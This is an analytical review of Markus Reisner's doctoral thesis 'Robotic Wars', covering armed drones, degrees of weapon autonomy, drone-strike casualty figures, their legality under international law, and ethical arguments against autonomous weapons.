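# Markus Reisner's Robotic Wars on the legitimacy of unmanned weapons

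## The book, its author and its question

*Robotic Wars* (2017), by Markus Reisner, is a German-language study of armed drones and other military robots, and of whether their use is lawful and ethically defensible. Reisner, an Austrian army officer and military historian, wrote it as a doctoral thesis in Interdisciplinary Legal Studies at the University of Vienna. His supervisor was Christian Stadler, who has published on just war and military ethics. Miles-Verlag later published the thesis as a book under the same title. A bookseller's description of the book repeats much of the thesis abstract and ends with the question of whether people want to let autonomous machines decide over life and death. This account follows the thesis, and page numbers refer to it.

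Armed drones became a public issue after 11 September 2001, when the United States began to use them for targeted killing, the planned killing of a selected person who is not in the attacker's custody. By December 2013, 82 states owned unmanned reconnaissance or weapon systems. The armed drones of those years were partially autonomous, which meant they could fly or track a target alone while a person decided whether to attack. Reisner wanted to know what would follow if engineers removed that person from the decision.

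His subtitle translates as "Foundations and limits of legitimacy in the use of military unmanned systems in modern conflict scenarios". Legitimacy is broader than legality, since a weapon might comply with every treaty in force and still lack a moral justification. The thesis therefore covers both law and ethics.

Reisner served from 2004 to 2013 in the Jagdkommando, Austria's special forces. On a foreign tour in Bosnia, as the responsible commander, he requested a tactical drone to reconnoitre a specific target. On another in Afghanistan, he saw armed forces fight with partially autonomous weapons, an experience that he writes left a lasting impression on him. During a sabbatical in 2009 and 2010 he advised EMT, a German maker of small military drones, and had long conversations with its engineers about the dual nature of what they were building. He later edited *Teilautonomisierte Kampfverbände*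 (2021), an Austrian military study of partially autonomous combat units, while working in the development department of the Theresian Military Academy.

He therefore knows from practice why a commander wants a drone overhead. He also writes for his own army, and one of his questions on page 10 is what equipment it should buy. This makes his opposition to full autonomy more interesting than the same view from a lifelong critic of the arms industry, but it is also a reason for some caution where he treats the military benefits as self-evident.

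### The question and the four parts

Reisner's research question, on page 6, is whether the use of increasingly autonomous unmanned weapon systems complies with existing international law and present-day ethical understanding, or whether states must extend the law and define exact ethical limits. Both could be true, because present drone use might comply with present law and states might still need new rules for weapons that nobody has built yet. The question also covers two kinds of machine, and evidence about remotely controlled drones does not automatically apply to fully autonomous weapons, which search for, select and attack targets in an open environment without real-time human control.

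Reisner divides the book into four parts with English titles. *Drone Killing* covers the history and types of unmanned systems and the conflicts in which armed forces use them. *Legal Killing*, the longest part at 110 pages, assesses drone strikes under the UN Charter and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the reason for the war. In *Just Killing* he discusses ethics, drawing on the philosophers of technology Martin Heidegger, Günther Anders and Herbert Marcuse. *Autonomous War* covers the systems he expects next and ends with four recommendations, one addressed to Austria. The first three parts each end with numbered interim findings.

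### Sources and method

Reisner works mainly by reading documents. He uses Heiner Legewie's steps for evaluating a text as a whole and Jürgen Bolten's "hermeneutic spiral", in which each closer reading of a part corrects the reader's understanding of the whole. He interprets legal texts chiefly by logical deduction and in light of their purpose.

Reisner's most important source is the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038*, a planning paper by the US Department of Defense. He relies on it because he thinks the United States sets the direction for everyone else. He also uses British doctrine, reports by UN special rapporteurs, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, and leaked files, including the Drone Papers on the news site The Intercept. In March 2016 he went to a trade fair for unmanned systems in Abu Dhabi, where he asked representatives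 of Lockheed Martin, General Atomics, Northrop Grumman and other firms about their research priorities. There he spoke with Christopher Dusseault, who had been in charge of arming the Predator drone at General Atomics.

Material of this kind is good evidence of what armed forces own and what they intend. The Roadmap, for instance, contains the Pentagon's count of 10,964 unmanned aircraft. Such material is much weaker evidence of how often crews misjudge a target or how many bystanders die, because planners have budgets to defend, company representatives at a fair have something to sell, and leaked files cover only what somebody chose to leak. Reisner concedes that the newest operations remain secret. Documents also cannot settle the ethical half of his question, so he has to argue for his answer.

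His treatment of one passage in the Roadmap is typical of his method. The American planners imagine a state called Norachi that shuts out nuclear inspectors. US drones watch its borders and find its weapons plants. When a convoy tries to carry weapons of mass destruction out of the country, manned and unmanned aircraft destroy it, while the commander follows by video and can intervene at any time. Reisner retells the story over several pages, then changes one assumption by giving Norachi unmanned weapons too. Aircraft on both sides now fire at each other under software control. Norachi's defences launch a missile at the American flagship without a human order, and the American response includes nuclear missiles. The change shows that the planners had chosen a technologically inferior opponent without examining that choice. The scenario doesn't show how likely such an escalation is, and it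 assumes that both governments would let software launch weapons of mass destruction.

### From automation to autonomy

Reisner found no definition of "drone", "robot" or "unmanned system" that states generally accept, and no general treaty on air warfare that might have supplied one. He therefore builds on the usage of the US armed forces, which other states and NATO largely follow. In this usage, a system is unmanned when a person controls the machine from a distance. The word "system" covers everything needed for that control. The US definition expressly includes the data network and the personnel, so an unmanned operation can involve a great many people even though none of them are on board.

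An unmanned weapon system is an armed machine with no one aboard that operates in the air, on land or at sea. British doctrine excludes cruise and ballistic missiles and describes unmanned aircraft as normally recoverable. Reisner makes the same distinction for the further reason that a cruise missile is hard to control once programmed and fired, whereas a drone can stay over an area for hours under its crew's direction.

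He next distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automatic machine follows a set process and adjusts itself using sensor readings, like a production line in a car factory or an airliner on autopilot. A person watches the displays and can step in. An autonomous machine works from a goal. Reisner uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, under which such a system must understand "higher level intent and direction", perceive its surroundings and choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its users can predict its overall behaviour, though perhaps not each action.

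Reisner describes degrees of autonomy by splitting a decision into the four steps of a cycle familiar in military writing: observe, orient, decide and act. For a machine, these steps are collecting information, analysing it, reaching a decision and carrying it out. The more of them a machine performs alone, the more autonomous it is. But counting steps can mislead, because a person may still make the most important decision even when a drone navigates, watches and tracks without help.

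The position of the human gives a better measure. Reisner takes three positions from *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots in Warfare*, which the European Parliament's Directorate-General for External Policies published in 2013:

- With a person *in the loop*, the weapon may navigate, detect targets and guide its missile, but it cannot attack without a human command in real time.
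- With a person *on the loop*, the weapon can go through the whole targeting process by itself, while someone supervises in real time and can override any attack.
- With the person *out of the loop*, the weapon searches for, identifies, selects and attacks targets, and nobody controls it in real time.

The European Parliament study also classifies weapons with nobody in the loop by their surroundings. Such a weapon is "automated" if it can attack only in a restricted and predefined environment, and "fully autonomous" if it can attack in an open and unpredictable one. Reisner accordingly describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship at close range, as automatic.

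The British definition of autonomy depends on what a machine can understand, while the European one depends on where it can operate and who controls it, so they can classify the same weapon differently. A weapon that flies over open country and strikes whatever matches a stored radar signature is fully autonomous by the European definition but not by the British one, because it cannot understand its commander's intent. Reisner needs the European definition for his argument because he objects that no person makes the decision to kill, and a crude machine can replace that person as completely as a sophisticated one.

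The usual term for armed machines at the autonomous end of the scale is lethal autonomous weapon system, and Reisner found no settled meaning for this term either. The ICRC reported after an expert meeting in March 2014 that no internationally agreed definition existed. For the meeting, it used the term for weapons that can independently select and attack targets, and it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as the "critical functions". Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, likewise start from the absence of human intervention in selecting and engaging the target.

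The ICRC's working definition does not require an open environment, so it could cover defensive guns that navies already use. Reisner reserves "fully autonomous" for attacking systems that he regarded in 2017 as still to come. Governments would find it much easier to sign a ban based on his definition, because it would mostly concern future weapons, whereas a ban based on the ICRC's might cover weapons they already have.

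### One mission, three positions

Reisner describes how the US Air Force steers its drones. A pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada sends commands by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein in Germany, and from there they travel by satellite to a drone over Afghanistan, with a delay of 1 to 1.5 seconds. Suppose, for example, that the drone is circling above a road and its sensors detect a truck.

If the pilot is in the loop, the aircraft may hold its course and keep the camera on the truck by itself. The crew study the pictures, for hours if necessary, to judge who might be inside and whether civilians are near, and they report any doubts up the chain of command. If the commander approves, the pilot fires and the missile guides itself to the truck. People do the orienting and deciding, with the machine helping them to observe and act.

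If the pilot is on the loop instead, software compares the truck with stored patterns, classifies it as a target and prepares the attack. The crew watch the same pictures and can call the attack off, but if they do nothing, the aircraft fires the missile. The value of their supervision depends on how much time they have. If the software allows ten seconds, they might notice a child beside the road. If it allows two, the delay on the satellite link alone would use up most of that time.

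With everyone out of the loop, a commander sends the drone to a district with a description of what counts as a target. The drone finds the truck, matches it to the description and fires, and no one in Nevada has seen the truck. People made decisions beforehand, when they wrote the software and chose the district, but none of them considered this particular truck and the people in it.

A case from the first pages of the thesis complicates the scheme. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system connects radar, databases and missiles, and it pushes operators towards a supervisory role because an incoming missile leaves them so little time. The captain still gave the order himself, believing the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William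 Fogarty, reported that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. Reisner instead blames a false classification by Aegis, and wrongly writes that the official US inquiry found the same. On both accounts a person was in the loop, but a human command is little safeguard if the person giving it has no time or no reliable picture of the situation. Reisner later asks for an agreed definition of "meaningful" human control, which is a stricter standard than requiring a person to give the order to fire.

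### Absent soldiers and absent judgement

On page 107 Reisner names the safety of the operators as the central argument for unmanned systems, and on the next page he describes the soldier's growing absence from the battlefield. In his recommendations he insists that the decision over life and death must remain with human beings. These positions are compatible because remote control takes soldiers out of danger while still relying on their judgement. Full autonomy removes that judgement without making a remote pilot in Nevada any safer, since the pilot was already out of the enemy's reach.

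Reisner does not always distinguish between the two. Under a heading about efficiency gains through increasing autonomy, he lists lower risk to soldiers, unbroken observation of large areas and precise strikes without delay. Remotely controlled drones already offered most of this when he wrote. The military case for more autonomy has to rest on other advantages, chiefly speed and the ability to keep operating when the data link fails. Link failure is a real concern. He cites reports that in 2014 electronic jamming repeatedly forced Austrian-made drones on an observation mission in Ukraine into automatic emergency landings.

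Ship defence is the hardest case for the distinction. A sailor may be too slow to respond to an incoming missile, so keeping a person in the loop, rather than letting the faster machine respond, could get the crew killed. Reisner sets such defensive systems apart and objects to weapons that would go out and select people to attack.

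## Drone strikes in Afghanistan and elsewhere, and the law

Reisner's main case is Operation Haymaker, a secret American campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Kunar and Nuristan, two mountainous Afghan provinces near the Pakistani border. He knows it from sixteen military slides in the Drone Papers, which The Intercept published in October 2015. The US government later prosecuted Daniel Hale for the leak, and the San Francisco Chronicle (2021) complained that the mainstream press paid little attention.

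### Who died in Operation Haymaker

Reisner counts 60 operations between 1 January 2012 and 28 February 2013. In 56, US forces attacked from the air, almost always with Predator drones or the larger Reaper, and the military recorded 219 people as "enemy killed in action". In the other four, special forces captured four people. One prisoner, a mid-ranking Taliban commander, told his interrogators that nothing frightened the Taliban more than drones and aerial bombing. According to the slides, the Taliban no longer regarded the two provinces as a safe haven and were moving into Pakistan. Reisner infers that American leaders believed they had a very effective tool. He adds in a footnote that the slides do not show whether the dead were in fact enemy fighters.

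Reisner leaves out the most important number in the slides, which is how often a strike killed the person the crew were after. The military called this a "jackpot". In *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, his report on the slides for The Intercept, Ryan Devereaux (2015) found no more than 35 jackpots from the airstrikes. His source told him that every mission began as a search for one particular person. If so, at least 21 of the 56 strikes failed to kill that person, although the average strike killed about four people. Assuming the 219 dead include the 35 jackpots, roughly five in six were not the intended target. The proportion was higher during one five-month period, for which The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary* gives 155 dead and 19 jackpots. Reisner knew of this finding, because on page 180 he cites a HuffPost article with "nearly 90 percent" in its title, but he uses it only to show that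 the media report many civilian deaths.

These figures don't show how many civilians died. The roughly 184 people whom nobody had singled out are not a count of civilians, because a man beside the target might have been his bodyguard or his neighbour. The leaker himself cautioned that they were not all necessarily innocent, as Fortune (2015) reported. He also told Devereaux that the military labelled dead men of fighting age as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise, so the 219 are not a reliable count of fighters.

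The two accounts also differ on prisoners. Reisner reports four, while Devereaux writes that ground raids during Haymaker captured "scores" of people. If Devereaux is right, Reisner's figure makes the campaign look more exclusively lethal than it was.

### Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The United States flew its first armed Predator over Afghanistan in October 2001. In November 2002 a drone in Yemen killed Kamal Derwish, an American citizen, and Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, whom the US held responsible for the attack on the warship USS *Cole*. Reisner calls the Yemen strike the first drone attack of the "war on terror" outside Afghanistan. Strikes in Pakistan began in June 2004, and Reisner dates the first strikes in Somalia to 2011.

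Reisner counts 48 known targeted killings by drone under George W. Bush and 307 under Barack Obama from 2009 to 2013, including 122 in 2010. He presents these as overall totals, but they almost certainly cover only Pakistan. On page 181 he gives 401 strikes in Pakistan by early 2016 and assigns 353 of them to Obama, which leaves 48 for Bush, the same number as the supposed overall total. The true totals must be higher, because Operation Haymaker alone added 56 strikes in Afghanistan, but the number of strikes did rise steeply under Obama.

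Reisner takes his casualty figures from two American projects that compile reports of strikes, the Long War Journal and New America:

| Count, to early 2016 | Strikes | Militants killed | Civilians killed | Unidentified dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long War Journal, Pakistan | 389 | 2,789 | 158 | not given |
| New America, Pakistan | 401 | up to 3,026 | 315 | 278 |
| Long War Journal, Yemen | 122 | 608 | 105 | not given |
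| New America, Yemen | 140 | up to 1,022 | 93 | 49 |

On these figures, civilians made up between 5 and 15 percent of the dead. Reisner also cites what he calls a serious estimate of one in three, and a claim by the journalist Jeremy Scahill and some campaign groups of up to fifty civilians for every terrorist. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, whose totals the San Francisco Chronicle reported, counted between 8,858 and 16,901 dead in four countries since 2004, including up to 2,200 civilians, though its count also covers other covert operations. Reisner concedes that the true ratio is unknown. Yet he blames high civilian losses on operators often giving little thought to who was near a target, and this argument assumes that the higher estimates are correct.

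In May 2013, the Obama administration adopted a standard of "near certainty" for strikes away from recognised war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. They also had to find that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. Reisner stresses that near certainty is less than certainty. He treats the 2016 release of the underlying guidance as a first step towards openness, although the White House fact sheet he quotes dates from 2013. The standard did not apply to areas of active hostilities such as Afghanistan. Devereaux describes a strike request from Haymaker that required only a "low" probability of collateral damage.

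By Reisner's account, Obama authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command in 2012 to carry out signature strikes, which targeted people based on a pattern of behaviour rather than a confirmed identity. Analysts built up the pattern from intercepted calls, informants and aerial images. Earlier attacks had mostly been against people on target lists.

### The legal test, applied to one strike

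Reisner applies the UN Charter and human rights law as well as international humanitarian law. The Charter governs whether a state may use force on another's territory, and human rights law protects people outside armed conflict. A strike must satisfy every rule that applies to it. Reisner points out on page 211 that a foreign state is not entitled to enter a country just because someone there is a lawful target.

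Suppose that in 2012 an American crew is using a Reaper to follow a man through Pakistan's border region. They believe he commands a Taliban unit that attacks troops in Afghanistan. He sets off in a pickup truck with two armed companions along a road that passes a farm where a family is working.

Reisner finds nothing unlawful about the aircraft itself. He follows the HPCR Manual, a Harvard University restatement of the law of air warfare, which classes an armed drone as a weapon system and the missile it carries as the weapon. The Reaper drone carries the Hellfire missile, which helicopters also fire and no treaty bans. A strike with poison gas would be illegal whether or not the aircraft had a pilot on board. Some critics call it treacherous to kill from a height at which the victim cannot see the aircraft. Reisner replies that snipers and high-flying bombers also kill without warning,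 and that the ban on perfidy covers only the abuse of an enemy's trust in the protection of the law.

It matters who operates the drone. Under the manual's definition, a military aircraft must have military markings, a military commander and a crew under military discipline. Reisner argues that CIA officers who take part in hostilities are civilians without a combatant's immunity, so they could face prosecution. The crew in the example belong to the US Air Force.

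#### Force on another state's territory

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, and Reisner reads it as covering any military force on foreign soil. A state may still use force in self-defence under Article 51, with the authority of the Security Council, or with the consent of the government concerned.

The United States relied on self-defence in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, with support from two Security Council resolutions, and later on the Afghan government's invitation. Iraq also asked for help. Pakistan condemned the strikes in public, but Reisner believes it tolerated them at least for a time, because American drones flew from the Pakistani airfield at Shamsi. Pakistan closed the base to them after US aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. He suspects a similar arrangement with Yemen. He sees no government in Somalia capable of giving consent,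 though Washington had formally recognised one in January 2013.

For the man in the truck, the answer depends on whether Pakistan consented at the time. If it did, the crew may go on to the next question. Otherwise, the United States has to justify the strike as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

The United States holds that Article 51 covers such strikes anywhere in the world. In September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against those behind that month's attacks and those who harboured them. The Obama administration described the result as an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". On this view the United States may act where the local government cannot or will not stop the threat.

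Reisner accepts the self-defence argument for Afghanistan immediately after the attacks, but not as a permanent, worldwide permission. Self-defence requires an armed attack of some gravity, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can invoke it against a group that is not itself a state. He also concludes that strikes in Pakistan without its agreement would break international law. For this he relies on *Congo v. Uganda*, in which the International Court of Justice held that Congo's failure to stop attacks from its soil did not entitle Uganda to send in troops. He admits that the ruling is controversial. It is also too narrow to establish his conclusion, because the court expressly left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

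Reisner's stronger objection is that the states carrying out the strikes decide for themselves who counts as a terrorist, using intelligence that nobody else can check. For most countries, however, he speaks only of a legal "grey area". The term fairly describes the disagreement among lawyers, but a commander cannot use it to decide whether to fire.

#### An armed conflict and a lawful target

The laws of war apply only in an armed conflict. To decide whether fighting between a state and an armed group qualifies, Reisner uses the test from the *Tadić* case at the Yugoslavia tribunal, which requires prolonged armed violence and an organised group. He wants courts and governments to interpret this test narrowly, so that the battlefield does not extend to wherever a suspect is.

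The Taliban's war in Afghanistan plainly met the test for an armed conflict. But Reisner reads Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for conflicts within a state, as applying only in the country where the fighting takes place. A drone crew targeting a truck in Pakistan would therefore need to show an armed conflict there too, or argue that the Afghan war extends to its fighters when they cross the border.

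In an armed conflict, a drone crew must distinguish fighters from civilians. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that sets out this rule, but Reisner holds that the rule binds every state as customary law. Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it harms a party's military operations, causes that harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other.

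A confirmed commander is a lawful target, but confirmation is difficult even with good intelligence. One Haymaker strike targeted a Taliban subcommander named Qari Munib. The strike request listed confidence as between nine and ten out of ten. The crew matched a man on camera to a phone signal associated with Munib and killed him. Devereaux found that NATO announced five days later that Afghan and coalition troops had just killed Munib in an operation, so it is unclear whom the drone had hit.

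If the crew don't know who the man is and have only seen him carry a rifle and meet other armed men, attacking him on that basis would be a signature strike, which Reisner would reject. Such conduct is weak evidence of anything in this region.

#### Bystanders, capture and surrender

The family at the farm are civilians, but their presence does not automatically rule out an attack. The expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and the attackers must take all feasible precautions. On page 183 Reisner calls every civilian death a clear breach of the law, but six pages later he contradicts this by correctly accepting that a lawful attack may cause some incidental deaths. In the example, the crew can easily avoid endangering the family by waiting until the truck has passed the farm, because the Reaper can stay overhead.

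This ability to wait is why Reisner thinks the duty of precaution favours remotely controlled drones. The record in Afghanistan gives reason to doubt this. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military, told Devereaux that drone strikes there were ten times more likely to kill civilians than strikes by conventional aircraft. He blamed the camera's narrow field of view, which he compared to looking through a soda straw, and the fact that the people involved were scattered across the globe. Much of his work is classified, and drones may have flown different kinds of mission from manned aircraft, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the drones themselves. It does undermine any assumption that precise missiles and long observation are enough to protect bystanders.

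The crew probably have no obligation to try to capture the man instead, because no American troops are near the road. The jurist Jean Pictet argued that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can wound. Israel's Supreme Court has accepted a duty to capture where soldiers and bystanders would be safe enough, and Nils Melzer, a legal adviser to the ICRC, limits the duty to places where the attacker has sufficient control. Reisner would welcome a general duty but finds too little state practice to prove that one exists.

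If a drone crew's first missile wrecks a truck and the commander crawls out badly wounded, he is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and the crew may not fire at him again. This rule applies even though a drone cannot take prisoners. Reisner writes that videos of drone attacks show second missiles hitting people in this condition.

#### When human rights law applies instead

If there is no armed conflict, a targeted commander is a suspect with a right to life and a fair trial. Reisner quotes the lawyer Markus Löffelmann, who lists the few grounds on which a state may kill a suspect, such as averting a present danger to life or preventing an escape. These grounds would not normally justify killing a commander as he drives along a country road.

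Human rights also continue to apply during a conflict. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right not to be killed arbitrarily still applies in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines what is arbitrary. The court gave this opinion in 1996, but Reisner dates it to 2004 on page 210. His footnote cites a paper on the 2004 opinion about Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, so he appears to have confused the two opinions.

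The strike could therefore be lawful if Pakistan consented, the armed conflict extended to that road, the crew had correctly identified the commander, and the truck was clear of the farm. If any one of these facts were different, the strike could be unlawful, and the crew in Nevada can see only some of them on their screens.

### Reisner's verdict

Reisner concludes that armed drones are lawful in principle. International humanitarian law permits their use in armed conflict, including for targeted killing, as long as the attack brings a real military advantage and respects the limits above. He condemns signature strikes as a clear violation of the law's basic principles. He also considers it unlawful to plan an attack so that nobody survives, or to fire again at people who can no longer fight.

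Reisner's condemnation of signature strikes is too broad. Soldiers have always been allowed to shoot at people whose names they don't know, and the ICRC criteria he uses concern what a person does. A crew who see a man firing a mortar at a base may attack him without identifying him. Reisner's objection holds where the behaviour is ambiguous, as when a group of young men with rifles gathers at a house. According to Scahill, the CIA routinely attacked gatherings of "military-aged males" without evidence that they belonged to a terrorist group. If so, those attacks were illegal on any reading of the rule.

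The ban on leaving no survivors has a firmer legal basis, since the second protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly forbids ordering it. Intent can be hard to prove, however. A second missile is lawful if the crew fire it at an armed man who is still fighting, but not if they fire it at a wounded man who has stopped.

Reisner holds the pilot and the chain of command responsible for such violations. This works for remotely controlled drones because people make the decisions, but he doubts it would work for fully autonomous weapons.

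### Whether killing leaders works

A legal strike can still be a mistake. Reisner thinks that killing leaders often produces a Pyrrhic victory, because the attackers kill one commander but the deaths of bystanders bring the movement new recruits. In a secret 2009 review, which WikiLeaks published, the CIA warned that attacks on leaders could increase support for insurgents and open the way for more radical groups, though it also found them useful as part of a broader strategy. In 2015 four former US drone operators wrote to Obama that the killing of innocent civilians had fuelled hatred and helped groups such as Islamic State. Reisner also points to the failed car bombing in Times Square in May 2010, which a leader of the Pakistani Taliban described as revenge for drone strikes.

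Reisner also reports evidence in favour of drone strikes. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, called drones the most effective tool of the previous five years for protecting Americans from terrorists, though he was defending his own agency's programme. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi offer better support in a 2015 study that Reisner attributes to the RAND Corporation. They found that drone strikes in Pakistan were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but they did not claim that the effect lasted.

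The study and Reisner's doubt can both be correct, because a strike may disrupt a group for weeks but strengthen it over years. Reisner has little evidence about the longer period. The operators were reporting their beliefs, and one bomber's stated motive does not show how many people joined a group because of drones. His claim on page 217 that force generally fails to resolve conflicts in the long run goes well beyond this evidence.

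Haymaker supports Reisner's doubt more than he realised. The slides recorded the Taliban's retreat from the two provinces, but Devereaux reports that the campaign did not significantly weaken al-Qaeda there. Farouq al-Qahtani, a senior al-Qaeda figure whom US forces had hunted during the operation, survived until 2016. Devereaux also describes Haji Matin, a timber trader in Kunar. Early in the war, a business rival falsely denounced him to the Americans, who bombed his house, killing several of his relatives, and turned one of his lumberyards into an outpost. Matin survived and became a formidable insurgent leader.

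## Why Reisner rejects machines that decide to kill

After an unlawful drone strike, prosecutors can begin with the pilot and work their way up the chain of command. In *Just Killing*, the third part of the thesis, Reisner asks what they could do if no pilot had made the decision. He thinks existing law may not be enough for fully autonomous weapons, so he looks to ethics for a limit on them.

Reisner rejects machines that decide to kill because courts might find nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing, a machine cannot show mercy, killing by machine violates human dignity, and people tend to lose control of the technology they create. Only the arguments from mercy and dignity would still apply to a machine that never broke the law.

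### Who would be responsible

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Reisner sees no reason for this to change when those forces include robots. He rejects the excuse that deaths caused by a software fault were beyond a government's control. He cites the international lawyer Robin Geiss, who proposes strict liability. Under this rule, a state would be liable for harm caused by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault, because using such weapons is inherently risky.

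Criminal law is harder to apply because a court must convict a particular person, normally for something that person intended or knew about. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing it cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians commits a crime. Reisner would also prosecute a programmer who deliberately made the weapon ignore the difference, though he notes that the lawyer Rieke Arendt doubts whether the programmer's contribution is direct enough.

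The gap in responsibility appears when everyone has acted in good faith. A commander may trust the manufacturer's assurances, and the programmers may prepare for every situation they can think of, but a weapon that learns from experience can still do something none of them foresaw. The machine has no intentions for a court to judge. Reisner concludes on page 253 that human responsibility decreases as the machine's autonomy increases.

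This problem is real but smaller than he suggests. The state and any reckless commander remain liable. The remaining cases resemble fatal accidents, for which criminal courts often convict nobody even when a person pulled the trigger. Governments could reduce the gap further by making it a crime for commanders to deploy weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. Reisner asks for a review of international criminal law to find such gaps. The responsibility argument therefore supports a ban on unpredictable weapons, but not on every weapon that selects its own targets.

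### Mercy

On page 271 Reisner argues that a person may spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, while a machine always follows its protocol. A soldier might come across an enemy sentry asleep beside his rifle. The sentry is a lawful target, but the soldier can take him prisoner or leave him. A robot ordered to attack armed enemies would shoot him.

Reisner's claim that a robot would always act as effectively as possible is too strong, because programmers could build in restraint, for example by telling it not to shoot at sleeping people. But they can only write rules for cases they have thought of, whereas a soldier can respond to a case that nobody expected.

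The same soldier might also kill a prisoner in revenge for a dead friend. Reisner accepts this, and on page 277 he includes fear, hatred and anger in human reason alongside compassion. He offers no evidence on whether people at war would be safer without both the mercy and the anger. He also praises drones because their pilots decide without the stress of battle. This fits his case against machines only if distance removes a pilot's fear and leaves his compassion intact, yet he warns in his abstract that killing from far away may reduce an operator's inhibitions.

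### Dignity

Reisner takes his account of dignity from a formula familiar in German constitutional law, which holds that treating a person as an object or a mere means violates that person's dignity. He writes that every human being is unique, so a decision to kill one requires an act of conscience, whereas a robot treats a person as an object and kills as the result of a calculation.

This argument does not depend on how well the robot performs, which makes it the best basis for an absolute ban. But by the same argument, much ordinary warfare would also be illegitimate. Reisner says that a person who kills must look at his opponent, attribute guilt to him and examine whether killing him is legitimate (p. 315). Few soldiers in battle could do this, and a gunner who shells a trench from ten kilometres away knows nothing about the individual men in it. The law does not require it either, since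 an enemy soldier is a lawful target even if he has done nothing wrong.

A more modest version of the dignity argument would avoid this problem by limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search by itself. The gunner at least decides to attack a particular place at a particular time, and he can find out something about who is there. A commander who sends a weapon to search a whole district for a week leaves those choices to software. Reisner comes close to this version on page 279, where he wants rules on the duration and area of autonomous missions.

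### Heidegger, Anders and Marcuse

Reisner draws on three philosophers to support the claim that technology escapes its makers' control. In lectures in 1949 and 1953, Martin Heidegger argued that technology is more than a neutral tool, because it leads people to see nature as a stock of energy and material to exploit. He called this condition the *Gestell*, often translated as "enframing". People believe they control technology while they increasingly serve it. Heidegger hoped that reflection could bring a "turn". Reisner infers that people must not accept autonomous weapons uncritically or let machines displace them.

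Günther Anders, a student of Heidegger's, had worked on an American assembly line. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. His main example was the atomic bomb, whose builders could not imagine what it would do. Anders argued that people are ashamed of their own imperfection and keep improving their machines until they merely attend to them. Reisner fears that this will happen to the operators of autonomous weapons, and that after a fault or a cyberattack they will sit in front of black screens with no idea how to intervene.

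Herbert Marcuse, who also studied under Heidegger, argued in *One-Dimensional Man* that modern governments maintain their power by controlling technology. In a later essay he added that interests in domination already shape a machine's design. Reisner sees the same forces at work when politicians, armed forces and the arms industry search for a perfect weapon. He says progress must stop where people give up the decision over life and death.

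None of the three philosophers establishes that limit. Heidegger supports careful thought about new weapons, which might lead to a ban or to conditional approval. Marcuse criticizes the interests behind a technology, and a drone with a pilot can serve those interests just as well. Reisner even uses Marcuse, along with the political scientist Herfried Münkler, to criticize present drone warfare. Münkler says that drones can contain an enemy but contribute nothing to building a state.

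Anders creates the greatest difficulty for Reisner. Anders wrote that pressing a button to destroy a city on another continent is the same kind of activity as stamping sheet metal, and in his example a human presses the button. If distance and machinery prevent that person from understanding what he is doing, the criticism applies to the pilot in Nevada, whom Reisner defends. Anders helps explain why a person who supervises a complex weapon may not really control it, but this is a reason to doubt human supervision as well as full autonomy.

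### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposes to build the limits into the weapon's software. Reisner quotes his definitions of four components:

- The *ethical governor* checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. It can block the action or change it into a permissible one.
- *Ethical behavioural control* works earlier, on the separate behaviours from which the robot builds its actions, so that none of them produces a lethal response outside the permitted limits.
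- The *ethical adaptor* changes the rules after a mission or a violation, but can only make them stricter. It may use numerical equivalents of guilt or remorse to do so.
- The *responsibility advisor* tells the operator and commander before the mission what they will be responsible for. They must explicitly accept this before they can use the weapon, and again if they override one of its ethical limits.

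Suppose a robot detects an armed man at the entrance to a hospital. Behavioural control should keep the robot from proposing an attack on a protected building. If it proposes one anyway, the governor should block the attack. If the robot still kills a patient, the adaptor tightens the rules for the next mission, and investigators can identify the officer who accepted responsibility for sending the robot.

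During the mission, the software does the checking unless an operator intervenes, so Reisner's description of the design as a way to keep a human being as the final check is misleading. The advisor partly answers his worry about responsibility, since it identifies a person responsible for each deployment. But an officer's acceptance of that responsibility has little value if he cannot predict what the robot will do.

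Reisner doubts that engineers can make the design work. He says that nobody should use such software for life-and-death decisions until people can assume that it works without error (p. 274). Arkin replies to such critics that human soldiers also make mistakes and commit crimes, so a robot should have to do better than they do, not be perfect. He and his opponents have also argued this in German in *Kontroversen der Militärethik & Sicherheitskultur*, where his article on autonomous weapons and bystander deaths appears beside Stephen Goose's case for a preventive ban (Arkin, Goose and colleagues, 2014).

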